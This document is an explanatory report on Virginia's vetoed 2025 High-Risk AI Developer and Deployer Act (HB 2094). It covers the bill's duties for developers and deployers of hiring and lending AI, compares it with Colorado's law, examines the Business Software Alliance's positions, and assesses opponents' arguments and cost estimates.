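# The Business Software Alliance and Virginia's vetoed High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act (HB 2094)

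## What would HB 2094 have required of companies?

HB 2094 was a 2025 Virginia bill to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important. Its sponsor, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, filed it on 7 January 2025, the House of Delegates passed it on 4 February and the Senate passed it on 19 February, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025). The Senate vote was 21 to 19. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, so it never took effect. Had he signed it, Virginia would have become the second US state, after Colorado, with a general law on high-risk AI.

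The Business Software Alliance (BSA) was one of the trade groups that took part in the debate. Its *BSA Statement on Governor Youngkin's Veto of HB 2094* (2025) describes BSA as the global trade association of the enterprise software industry. Its members, which include AI, cybersecurity and cloud computing companies, sell software to other businesses rather than to the public, so they have a direct interest in how a law splits responsibility between the seller of an AI system and the buyer.

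### Developers and deployers

HB 2094 distinguished between developers and deployers. It defined a developer as a business that builds a high-risk AI system offered in Virginia, or that intentionally and substantially modifies one. A deployer was a business that uses such a system to make an important decision about someone in Virginia.

BSA had argued for this division well before the bill. Its position paper *AI Developers and Deployers* gives the example of a bank that buys software to sort loan applications. The developer knows what data trained the system and how its features work, but it doesn't deal with borrowers or choose which loans to approve. The bank does both, so it can assess the fairness of its own lending and add safeguards. If a law made either company responsible for the other's part, that company would lack the information or the control to comply. Privacy laws already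 make this kind of distinction between "controllers", which decide how and why to process personal data, and "processors", which handle the data on their behalf. A later BSA paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, adds "integrators", which build another company's AI model into their own product. HB 2094 had no such category, but where there were several developers, it limited each one's duties to its own contribution.

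The argument about information is a good one, but it also suits companies that mostly sell AI rather than use it. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* that large technology companies used it during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, hoping to reduce their own duties. She counts two obligations for developers in HB 2094 and three for deployers. This count is a rough measure because some obligations are much heavier than others, but most of the work under the bill would have fallen on deployers.

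For example, a Virginia employer might buy résumé-screening software that a vendor trained on past hiring records. The software scores each applicant and rejects everyone below a cut-off before a recruiter sees their applications. Under HB 2094, the vendor would have been the developer and the employer the deployer, provided that the software counted as high-risk.

### Which systems counted as high-risk

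The final text of the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) defines an AI system as one based on machine learning, meaning statistical models built from data. The vendor's trained model fits this definition, but a hand-written rule that discards every résumé without the word "degree" does not.

A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets education, housing, insurance, a financial, lending, or legal service, marital status, access to employment or health care, or release from prison or court supervision.

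Under the bill, an AI system is high-risk if its purpose is to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor must be generated by an AI system, be capable of changing the outcome, and serve as the "principal basis" for the decision. "Principal basis" means that the company uses the output without human review or involvement or without meaningful consideration by a human. The second "or" is ambiguous. If the absence of either one is enough, the software is still covered when a recruiter clicks "reject" without reading the file. If both must be absent, that click might count as human involvement and exempt the software. The definition is also circular because it refers to the output of a "high-risk" system, the term it helps define.

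Under the bill, a system is not high-risk if it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The bill also excludes 19 technologies, including spreadsheets, databases, cybersecurity tools, autonomous vehicles, and chatbots whose use policy forbids discriminatory or unlawful content.

The screening software in the example is therefore high-risk, because it rejects people with no human involved. If it only ranked the résumés and a recruiter then read them all, it would probably fall outside the bill, both because a person would consider each application and because ranking looks like a preparatory task. Whether the bill covers the product could thus depend on how the employer sets it up.

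The bill also applies only to systems "specifically intended" for these decisions. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that a system might fall outside the bill if its developer did not intend a high-risk use, even if a deployer used it that way. An employer that used a general-purpose writing assistant to reject applicants could make this argument, although the text does not specify whose intention counts.

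The harm in question is algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. Because the definition covers only unlawful discrimination, the bill would mostly have added duties of care and paperwork around conduct that other laws already forbid. Complying with it would not have protected companies from claims under those laws.

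### Whether job applicants counted

Law firms disagreed about whether the bill covered hiring. A consequential decision had to affect a "consumer", which the bill defined as a Virginia resident "acting only in an individual or household context", excluding anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". WilmerHale concluded that this created an exemption for employers using AI. Alston & Bird wrote that the bill did not apply to employers' decisions about employees and contractors, but did not discuss applicants. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, argued that applicants were covered because a person looking for work acts for personal reasons and enters an employment context only after being hired. Saul Ewing, in *Virginia Passes Second Of Its Kind AI Anti-Discrimination Statute*, thought the bill would likely also cover terminations, and Fisher Phillips included promotions among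 the covered decisions.

WilmerHale's reading has some support in ordinary speech, where applying for a job counts as acting in an employment context. The word "only" also supports it. But "access to employment" is on the list of consequential decisions, and those decisions must affect a consumer. If neither applicants nor employees are consumers, the item applies to nobody, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The Virginia General Assembly also instructed courts to construe consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

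The exemption for AI systems that the federal government acquires also suggests that the bill covered employment decisions. The exemption does not apply to systems used for decisions about employment or housing, an exception with little point if employment decisions never counted. Virginia's drafters may have carried this clause over from Colorado's law, which has nearly the same one, so it is weaker evidence than the difference between the two laws' lists of covered decisions. Colorado's list includes "employment or an employment opportunity", whereas Virginia's includes only "access to employment", which is a natural way to protect people seeking a job but not those who already have one.

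Ogletree Deakins therefore seems to have the better reading, which is that the bill covered job applicants but not current employees. Promotions and dismissals would then fall outside the bill, contrary to what Fisher Phillips and Saul Ewing say. In a letter of 16 February 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America (EPIC (2025)) asked senators to delete the exclusion so that the bill would protect workers. The letter did not distinguish applicants from employees. Because of the veto, no court ruled on the question.

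### What the vendor owed the employer

If applicants count, the vendor owes them a duty of care. This means it is legally required to take reasonable care to protect them from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the uses it intended and contracted for.

Most of the vendor's specific duties, however, run to the employer. The Virginia General Assembly barred a developer from supplying a high-risk system without documents that explain:

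- what the system is for, what it produces, and how people should and should not use it;
- its known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination;
- how the developer tested its performance and what it did to reduce those risks;
- how the buyer can monitor the system once it is in use.

The vendor would also have had to supply, as far as feasible and necessary, the information the employer needed for its own impact assessment. If the vendor later made a deliberate change that created a new material risk of discrimination, it would have had 90 days to update the documents. It could have withheld trade secrets and information that would create a security risk.

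The bill did not specifically require developers to describe their training data, although Alston & Bird's summary attributes a duty to disclose data governance measures to both states. This omission matters for résumé screening because a model trained on past hiring records may reproduce the preferences of the people who made those hires. An employer might have been able to get this information under a clause requiring developers to provide any additional documents reasonably necessary to understand the outputs and monitor for discrimination.

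The final text kept a duty to label AI-generated content, which several commentaries mention, but only for developers of high-risk generative systems. They would have had to make their synthetic output identifiable with standard tools or tools that the developer provides. The duty would not have covered an ordinary image generator, which makes no consequential decisions and so is not high-risk, although Ogletree Deakins thought the provision was aimed at deepfakes. Text-only content was also exempt, so a vendor whose software writes a summary of each applicant would not have had to label the summaries.

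### What the employer owed applicants

The employer would have had its own duty of care towards applicants. Before using the software, it would have needed a risk management policy and programme that named the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination. It would also have needed a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and safeguards, the data it takes in and the outputs it produces, how the employer measures its performance, whether it is valid and reliable, what the employer tells applicants, and how it will monitor results. The employer would have had to do a new assessment after any significant update, and to keep the records, including the raw data behind the evaluation, for at least three years after it stopped using the system.

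Employers would have had to notify applicants no later than when they used the system "to interact with" them. The notice had to explain in plain language which personal characteristics the system measures, how it measures them, why they are relevant, and what part people play in the decision. Ogletree Deakins took this to mean notice whenever a high-risk system makes a consequential decision, but the text is less clear. Software that scores résumés in the background does not obviously interact with anyone, so an employer might have argued that it owed no notice. The required contents suggest that notice was owed even then, since they concern the decision rather than a conversation.

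After deciding, the employer had to tell the applicant the result without undue delay. A rejected applicant could then have three further rights:

1. an explanation of the main reasons, including how far the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from;
2. a chance to correct inaccurate personal data;
3. an appeal, with human review if technically reasonable and practicable, unless an appeal would not be in the applicant's best interest.

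The rights to an explanation, correction and appeal would have applied only if the decision rested on personal data beyond what the applicant had supplied directly, a condition that Ogletree Deakins left out of its summary. An employer would have had to provide none of the three if its software scored only the résumé the applicant uploaded, but all of them if the software also looked up the applicant's social media profiles. Many applicants rejected by a résumé screener would therefore have learned the result but not the reasons.

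The employer would also have had to make available a statement summarising how it manages the risk of discrimination. If it altered the software enough to create a new material risk, for instance by retraining it on its own hiring records, it would also have taken on the developer's documentation duties. Ordinary customisation within the tool's purpose would not have triggered those duties, so long as it had a legitimate, nondiscriminatory business reason and did not materially change the risk.

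### Presumptions, exemptions and enforcement

Companies could have simplified compliance by following an established standard. The bill names the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A system that conformed to the latest version of either, or to another recognised framework, would have been presumed to meet the bill's "related requirements". A company that met the requirements for its role would in turn have been presumed to have used reasonable care, and the Attorney General would have had to produce evidence to rebut this. Because the first presumption covers only "related" requirements, a vendor's or employer's good risk management would presumably not have excused a failure to give an applicant a required notice.

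The bill had broad exemptions, which consumer advocates criticized. It exempted insurers under state supervision, and it treated banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders as compliant if a regulator's published guidance on high-risk AI applied to them. These exemptions covered the institution itself, so a qualifying bank that used the résumé software would seem to have owed its applicants nothing under the bill. Health care providers had a partial exemption, for example where a clinician must act on an AI system's recommendation. The bill also allowed any company to carry out internal operations in line with a consumer's reasonable expectations. A company would have had to prove that it qualified for any exemption it relied on.

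The bill did not cover governments either, because its definition of a "person" excluded them. A parole board therefore could not be a deployer, and a company that sold software only to parole boards would not be a developer, because it supplied no deployer. Faegre Drinker reported in *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) that Virginia was developing separate legislation for public bodies.

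Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill. A rejected applicant could have complained but not sued under it. Penalties would have been up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the violation was wilful, plus legal costs. Each violation would have counted separately, but the bill did not define what counted as one violation. If a court had counted each applicant as one, an employer that unlawfully screened 500 people would have faced up to $500,000 in penalties for non-wilful violations.

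Before suing, the Attorney General would have had to consult the company about whether it could fix the problem, and could then have chosen to allow it 45 days to do so, depending on factors such as the company's size and the likelihood of public injury. A company that found its own violation would have had a separate defence if, within 45 days of the discovery, it fixed the problem, notified the Attorney General and showed that it had mitigated any harm, and if it otherwise complied with the bill. The duties would have begun on 1 July 2026.

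### How the bill differed from Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as SB 24-205, has the same basic design as HB 2094. In slides for Colorado's AI task force, the Business Software Alliance (2024) welcomed the law's focus on high-risk uses and distinction between developers and deployers. The comparison here is with the law as enacted in 2024, before Colorado revised it.

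Colorado's law covered more systems than HB 2094. It had no "specifically intended" test, so coverage depended on what a system did in use. An AI output was a substantial factor if it "assists in making" a decision and could change the outcome. A recruiter who read every résumé alongside the software's score would have been using a high-risk system in Colorado, but probably not in Virginia.

Colorado also excluded fewer systems. It exempted only two of Virginia's four kinds of task, narrow procedural work and the detection of decision patterns, and attached a condition about human review to the second. It exempted nearly the same technologies as Virginia, though not autonomous vehicles, but only if they neither made a consequential decision nor were a substantial factor in one. Virginia's list had no such condition. Colorado also covered decisions about essential government services and the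 cost or terms of a service, which Virginia left out, while Virginia added decisions about marital status and release from prison or supervision.

The duties differed as well, as the two texts show. The Colorado penalty comes from Alston & Bird.

| | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by developers | None | Types of high-risk system offered and how the developer manages discrimination risks |
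| Public statement by deployers | How the deployer manages discrimination risks | The same, plus the types of system in use and the information collected |
| Reports to the Attorney General | None on the company's own initiative, except to use the cure defence | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination |
| Training data | No specific disclosure | Summary of data types and data governance measures |
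| Impact assessment | Before first use and before a significant update | At least once a year and after a substantial modification |
| Explanation, correction and appeal | After an adverse decision that used data beyond what the person supplied | After any adverse decision |
| Small deployers | No exemption | Partial exemption below 50 employees, on conditions |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful | $20,000 |

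Suppose that the vendor in the résumé example learns from its own testing that the software has been marking down women at one customer. Colorado's reporting duty would have required the vendor to tell the Attorney General and every employer it knew to be using the system. HB 2094 had no equivalent rule, so the other employers would have had to rely on the vendor's general duty of care. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, called the bill the "business-friendly analog" of Colorado's. That is fair overall, although small deployers would have been worse off in Virginia.

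Some opponents compared HB 2094 to the EU's AI Act. Caroli found that the bill did borrow several provisions from it, including the four kinds of task that are not high-risk, the content-marking rule and the rule that companies following a standard are presumed to comply. But the EU law regulates AI systems as products, with technical requirements for each one, and places most of the burden on the companies that build them. Fines for breaching its high-risk rules can reach €15 million.

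## Did BSA support the bill, and what did it ask for?

In its known public statements, BSA neither endorsed nor opposed HB 2094. It favoured the kind of law Virginia was considering and sent lawmakers comments on the text. The best guide to what it probably wanted is its 2024 letter on Colorado's AI bill.

### What BSA told Virginia

BSA wrote to Virginia lawmakers about the bill three times in early 2025, but the text of the letters, which are PDF files, was not accessible. It is therefore unconfirmed what BSA praised in each one, what it wanted changed, and whether it wrote "support", "support if amended" or neither. The letters are *Letter on Virginia's HB 2094* (2025), dated 24 January; *Letter to Virginia House Appropriations Committee on HB 2094* (2025), dated 28 January; and *Letter Regarding Virginia's House Bill 2094* (2025), dated 12 February. On its website, BSA introduces all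 three with the same sentence, which says that it "appreciates the opportunity to share insights" on AI and the bill.

The introductory sentence doesn't show whether BSA supported HB 2094, because BSA uses it whatever its view of a bill. BSA opened its 2024 Colorado letter, which mixed praise with requests, in nearly the same words, and did so again in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter about a later Colorado bill.

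In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB2094*, Heather Curry, who runs BSA's state advocacy, thanked the committee for considering BSA's attached comments but took no position in the entry itself. The Electronic Transactions Association and the R Street Institute declared their opposition, and the Transparency Coalition declared its support. The lack of a position in Curry's entry doesn't show that BSA was neutral, since Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that argued against the bill, wrote only "Please see attached" in its entry.

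The evidence does not show that the Business Software Alliance (BSA) supported HB 2094. After the veto, BSA said that the bill had "focused on the right set of issues" and described its own February letter as "specific feedback". BSA therefore approved of the bill's subject, but the word "feedback" suggests that it had asked for changes. Some other businesses did endorse the bill by the end of the session. Caitlin Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a Senate committee they supported the amended version. She did not mention BSA, although a short news story might easily leave it out.

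### Why BSA favours laws of this kind

BSA's members have a direct stake in rules about hiring software. In a letter to a Georgia legislator, BSA (2024) said its members sell human resource management programs, along with cloud storage, identity management and customer relationship software. Its members include Workday, a large vendor of human resources software, as well as Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP.

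BSA (2024) set out its policy most fully in a letter of 24 April 2024 to the chair of a Colorado Senate committee about SB 205, which became Colorado's AI law. It appealed to trust, arguing that where AI could affect civil rights or important life opportunities, the public should be assured that companies have vetted the system thoroughly and will keep monitoring it. It recommended risk management programmes and impact assessments for this purpose. It thought that both developers and deployers should carry out assessments, whereas HB 2094 required them only of deployers.

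These policies also make commercial sense for companies that sell software to other businesses. A law limited to high-risk uses does not cover most of their products. BSA's examples of low-risk AI were organising files, filling in forms for later human review, forecasting supply problems and detecting cyberattacks. Separating developers from deployers means that a vendor is not responsible for how a customer uses its product. These companies are also familiar with impact assessments, since privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required them for some uses of personal data.

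Consistency between states matters for a similar reason. A vendor that sells the same résumé-screening software in every state can prepare one set of documents if the laws match, but may need several if each state defines "high-risk" differently. BSA therefore urged Colorado to align its bill with SB 2, a similar bill then before Connecticut's legislature. SB 2 died that year, so BSA did not get the consistency it wanted.

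A business group can favour a law because it expects some regulation and prefers this version to a stricter one. BSA's support for the general approach is consistent with that motive, though its arguments may still be sincere and correct.

### What BSA asked Colorado to change

BSA told Colorado that the core of SB 205 was a "strong foundation", and then asked for several changes.

BSA wanted a narrower definition of a consequential decision. The Colorado bill covered decisions affecting access to a service or its "availability, cost, or terms". BSA proposed to cover only decisions about whether someone is eligible for a service and actually receives it. This would keep the law focused on the decisions with the largest effects but leave a serious gap in lending. If an AI system approved equally qualified borrowers but charged some of them higher interest because of their race, the AI law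 would not cover the system because no one would have been denied a loan. Other discrimination laws could still apply.

BSA also asked Colorado to remove the duty to report algorithmic discrimination to the Attorney General. It argued that a developer may have no continuing relationship with a customer after the sale, and that one customer's discriminatory use does not make every other use discriminatory. The second argument is sound if the problem comes from the customer's own settings, such as an employer choosing a cut-off score that excludes older applicants, but much weaker if the problem is in the model that every customer shares. For example, if a vendor trained its résumé screener on biased hiring records, a report from one employer would be useful to all the others.

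BSA's third request was to delete the bill's section on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It argued that the law should regulate risky uses rather than a type of technology. BSA probably has a stronger interest in this point now, because by April 2026 its members included OpenAI and Cohere, which build such models.

BSA also made two smaller requests. It asked that developers not have to explain how a person could monitor a system while a deployer was using it to make decisions, and it preferred clear requirements in the statute to a broad rulemaking process. It welcomed that only the Attorney General could enforce the bill and that individuals could not sue under it.

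In the letter, BSA did not object to the duty of care, although the Colorado bill already contained one. That September, after the bill had become law, BSA presented slides titled *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024) to Colorado's AI task force. The slides did not mention the duty. In them, BSA repeated its concerns about reporting and asked for clearer definitions of high-risk AI and of an "intentional and substantial modification", the kind of change that turns a company into a developer. It also wanted Colorado to clarify how the new consumer rights fitted with existing privacy rights.

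### How HB 2094 compared with those requests

Virginia lawmakers rewrote HB 2094 several times, mainly through substitutes, which replace a bill's full text. Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *HB 2094* (2025), gives the sequence. A House technology committee adopted a first substitute on 27 January, and the Appropriations Committee adopted another on 31 January. On 3 February the full House chose the Appropriations version and added amendments from Maldonado, the bill's sponsor. A Senate committee adopted its own substitute on 12 February, and both chambers passed that version.

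The table compares BSA's 2024 requests in Colorado with the first of these texts, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) as Maldonado introduced it, and the last, the Senate substitute.

| BSA's position in Colorado, 2024 | Introduced bill, 7 January 2025 | Senate substitute, 12 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by the Attorney General alone | Yes | Yes |
| No duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General | No such duty | No such duty |
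| No separate section on general-purpose models | No such section, but the labelling duty named these models | No such section, and the labelling duty no longer named them |
| Leave out decisions about cost or terms | Included | Left out |
| Clarify "intentional and substantial modification" | A change creating any new foreseeable risk of discrimination | A change creating a new material risk, with an exception for ordinary customisation |
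| Clarify how consumer rights fit with privacy law | Free-standing right to correct data | Right to correct data under Virginia's existing privacy law |
| No duty on developers to explain monitoring of a system in use | Duty included | Duty included |

The bill already met several of BSA's main requests when it was introduced, more than two weeks before the first of BSA's three letters. It had no reporting duty, although Colorado's law, on which Maldonado's bill was modelled, did. It also gave the Attorney General no general power to make rules.

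The Virginia House substitute of 27 January contained three more matches with BSA's requests: the removal of "cost or terms", the narrower definition of a modification, and the link to privacy law. The last two match less closely because BSA had asked Colorado for clarity on those points without proposing any wording.

### Changes that BSA had not requested in Colorado

The same House substitute made other changes that suited software vendors. The House committee deleted the introduced bill's category of "distributors", companies that make an AI system available without having developed it. Their duties included immediately withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system if they had reason to think it broke the law. The committee also added the rule limiting each developer's duties to its own contribution, which fits BSA's view that duties should follow a company's role.

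But the committee made the bill stricter for vendors in other ways. The introduced bill had put a duty of care only on deployers and distributors, and the substitute extended it to developers. It also introduced independent audits. A deployer could benefit from the presumption of reasonable care only if an auditor approved by the Attorney General had examined the system for bias, and the developer had to hire the auditor. An employer buying résumé software would therefore have had a strong reason to insist that its vendor pay for an audit. Each deployer would also have had to publish a web page describing the system's logic, the data it used and the results of the latest impact assessment.

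By 12 February, lawmakers had removed the audits, the web page and a requirement that developers summarise how they had checked their data sources for bias. They had also limited the developer's duty of care to risks from intended and contracted uses, and restricted explanations and appeals to decisions that used data beyond what the person had supplied. Some of these changes may have come from the House Appropriations Committee or Maldonado's amendments rather than the Senate.

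The limit on the duty of care fits BSA's argument that a developer often cannot see what its customers do. That argument does not justify deleting the data summary. BSA had told Colorado that a developer "would be able to describe the features of data" used to train a system, and gave this as an example of what developers know and deployers do not. If duties should depend on knowledge, it was reasonable to require the summary from developers.

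The bill also lost its rules for integrators, a category that Beth Waller and Austin had called a notable departure from Colorado's law in *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model*. Under the House substitute, an integrator that substantially modified a system would have taken over the developer's duties for those modifications, and every integrator would have had to tell deployers whose system was inside the product. Deleting the category spared integrators some paperwork but removed a rule that clearly relieved the original developer of those duties. The change could help or hurt BSA's members, depending on whether they were acting as integrators or original developers.

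Two less visible edits in the Senate substitute may have mattered more to BSA's members. The first changed the definition of a developer, which in earlier texts was a company whose high-risk system was "provided to consumers". Read literally, this might have excluded vendors that sold only to employers or banks, although the rest of the bill was plainly written as if they were covered. The Senate substitute made clear that they were covered by adding systems made available to deployers.

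The second edit helped vendors. The bill already treated banks subject to regulators' guidance on high-risk AI as compliant, and the Senate substitute extended this treatment to their "service providers". It also exempted systems developed "for" a regulated insurer, not only those the insurer developed or used itself. These changes might have freed a company selling loan software to banks or claims software to insurers from many of its duties under the bill. BSA did not request either change in Colorado.

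### Did BSA cause any of these changes?

The timing is only weak evidence that BSA's letters changed the bill. BSA sent its first letter on a Friday, and the House committee adopted its substitute the following Monday. That left little time for the letter to affect a full rewrite, unless BSA had already made the same points in private. The letter to the Appropriations Committee came three days before that committee's substitute, so it is the most likely of the three to have had an effect. The February letter has the same date as the Senate committee's substitute, which the Senate then passed without further amendment. If BSA asked in that letter for changes to the new text, lawmakers did not make them.

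BSA was also one of many groups asking for changes. Andrews quotes Maldonado telling the Senate committee on 12 February that she had worked on the bill for over a year with "tens and tens of stakeholders". Maldonado said that every stakeholder that had approached the senators had got something into the bill and failed to get something else. She had an interest in presenting her bill as a fair compromise, but the successive versions of the bill support her account. The House substitute added exemptions for telehealth providers and autonomous vehicles, extended the banks' exemption to mortgage lenders, and dropped a condition that the regulators' guidance be at least as strict as the bill. These changes mostly benefited industries other than enterprise software.

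Software companies may have had more influence before the bill reached Virginia. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, testified in 2024 that Colorado's bill drew on Connecticut's, which industry had shaped far more than consumer and worker groups had. It said the working group behind the Connecticut bill had four members from AI companies and their trade associations and none from unions or civil rights groups. It also said that key parts of the text followed a model bill from Workday almost word for word. The Center was asking for a stricter law, and Workday's model bill was not necessarily BSA's policy. But Virginia modelled HB 2094 on Colorado's law, so this history may explain better than any letter BSA sent in 2025 why the introduced bill already suited enterprise software vendors.

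## Who opposed the bill, and were their arguments sound?

Business, technology and conservative groups opposed HB 2094, saying it would burden too many companies. Consumer advocates also opposed it, saying companies could escape it too easily. The bill's text mostly supports the consumer advocates on coverage, but the business groups were right that the bill did nothing for small firms.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, hardened its position during the session. On 27 January 2025, it asked a House subcommittee not to pass the bill "as currently drafted", but called its goal "laudable" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). On 19 February, the day of the Senate vote, it asked Youngkin for a veto (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Its two main complaints were that nobody had checked what Virginia law already covered and that small businesses got too little relief. Lawmakers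 had narrowed the bill between the two requests but had addressed neither complaint.

### Existing discrimination law

The most common objection was that Virginia already bans discrimination, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, told the subcommittee in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that state and federal civil rights laws made algorithmic discrimination "already flatly illegal". The U.S. Chamber pointed to the Virginia Human Rights Act. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the same argument in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, on 19 March and urged the state to enforce its existing laws.

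They were right about the law, and HB 2094 covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. But a ban does little for people who can't tell when a company has broken it. An applicant rejected by résumé software may not know that software made the decision, and almost certainly doesn't know how it treated other applicants. The bill's requirements for testing, documentation and notices would have only partly solved this problem, because many rejected applicants would still have had no right to an explanation.

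The U.S. Chamber also suggested that the bill might conflict with existing law, but it identified no requirement in its letters that would have prevented a company from complying with both. The overlap would have created extra work for companies, but not contradictory requirements.

Chamber of Progress raised a more practical difficulty. Andrews reported that its lobbyist, Brianna January, argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from the training data or from the person who signs off on the decision. She concluded that people should have the same remedies online and offline. The difficulty is real, but it is also a good reason to make companies record how they tested a system and how they use it.

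Thierer added that the bill addressed "speculative future harms" from technologies that few people yet used. This is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Chamber's own letters, in which it says that businesses have used AI-enabled tools for decades and that 98% of small businesses use them now. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many firms use AI to hire or lend. But New York City already had a law on automated hiring tools, so at least the use of AI in hiring was not hypothetical.

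### Definitions and ordinary software

ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a conservative network of state legislators, wrote to Youngkin on 28 February that the bill's definitions threatened to cover "nearly all modern computing software" that uses machine learning or algorithms. ALEC Action conflated two of the bill's definitions, but the definition of an AI system was broad. Laura Caroli of the think tank CSIS notes that it left out a phrase about autonomy and adaptiveness from the international definition on which it drew, and warns that it could therefore cover simple, decades-old techniques. Her examples include hand-written rules of thumb, which the words "machine learning-based" seem to exclude, but a basic statistical model for predicting loan defaults could well have counted.

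However, the bill would have imposed duties only for high-risk AI systems. These would not have included a spam filter or a music recommender, which makes no important decision about anyone.

The Electronic Transactions Association (ETA), which represents payments companies, made a similar mistake. In its comment to the Virginia House of Delegates, it asked lawmakers to remove financial services from the list of consequential decisions, because the bill might otherwise cover software that sorts expenses for tax purposes or connects people with a financial expert. Neither normally determines whether someone gets a financial service. ETA's argument that the bill duplicated existing law was stronger, since lenders must already comply with the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lawmakers kept financial services on the list but treated many banks as compliant, which would not necessarily have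 helped a payments company that isn't a bank.

Thierer also objected to vague terms, and predicted that innovators would have to wait for officials to interpret them in a "highly politicized permitting process". The bill that passed created no permitting process. In his testimony he also complained about "distributors", a category that the House committee deleted the same day. The vagueness objection is fair even for the final text, because its definition of "principal basis" can be read in at least two ways. But a company unsure whether the bill covered it could often have reasonably argued that it did not.

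### Small firms and Virginia's technology jobs

The U.S. Chamber complained that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's privacy law, had no exemption for small businesses. ALEC Action, borrowing a phrase from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said such bills punish "Little Tech" and protect large companies that can afford the paperwork.

This is the strongest of the business objections. A risk management programme costs a ten-person letting agency far more, relative to its income, than it costs a national landlord. Some people on the other side agreed in part. Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told Andrews that the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers, although he thought those obligations reasonable in practice. Caroli, who rejected much of the industry's criticism, recommended simpler compliance for deployers because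 they are usually smaller and know less about AI. Her example was a public school working through a fifty-page technical standard, but Virginia's bill excluded public bodies, so a small private clinic or college would have been a better example.

The U.S. Chamber also wanted more protection for small businesses that act in good faith. The bill had some, but less than press reports implied. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) said violators would have 45 days to correct any problems, but the Attorney General could choose whether to offer that time. The R Street Institute (2025) also warned of "frivolous litigation" in a letter of 20 February urging a veto, but individuals could not sue under the bill.

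Kovacevich predicted that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town". The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, a free-market group, feared that it would harm the state's data centres, which the institute credits with 74,000 jobs. Both overlooked whom the bill regulated. Its duties depended on offering a high-risk system in Virginia or using one to make decisions about Virginians. A vendor that moved its engineers to Tennessee but kept its Virginia customers would have owed the same duties, and a data centre would not have become a developer by storing another company's software. A company could have escaped the duties by leaving the Virginia market, but it would have lost its customers there.

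### Where the cost figures came from

Opponents and law firms circulated several estimates of what the bill would cost, but none came with a published method that would let readers check it.

The largest estimate of the bill's total cost was $290 million. Kovacevich attributed it to an analysis by Chamber of Progress, which the trade publication CIO Dive dates to February 2025. In his article, he did not say how many companies the analysis counted, what it assumed each would spend, or whether the sum covered one year or several. He said only that each update to a model would add to the cost. He also valued Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so the bill would have cost the sector about a sixth of its value if it had paid alone. The estimate is easier to believe if it includes costs to the employers, landlords and lenders that use AI.

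Renee Ding, who manages a fund supporting Democratic candidates, replied in Cardinal News (2025) on 24 March that the figures "border on fraud", but she didn't identify an error in them. Her account of the bill was also questionable. She gave jail releases and legal marriage status as examples of what it would cover, but governments usually make those decisions, and the bill did not apply to governments.

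After the veto, a figure of "nearly $30 million" appeared in legal commentary. Ogletree Deakins credited it to unnamed "industry analysts". The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) stated it as fact within a summary of Youngkin's reasons, which could lead readers to attribute it to him. Both articles paraphrase the veto message's passage about smaller firms, but that passage gives no figure. The number may come from a misplaced decimal point, since $29 million is exactly a tenth of Chamber of Progress's total, but this is only a guess. Without a named source, the smaller figure deserves no more trust than the larger one.

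The third estimate is for individual companies. In *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025), a press release of 29 January, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy's policy director, Caleb Taylor, said that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. The press release gives no source for these figures. It links to the House substitute of 27 January, which included independent audits that lawmakers later removed, so the estimate was for a more demanding bill than the one that passed.

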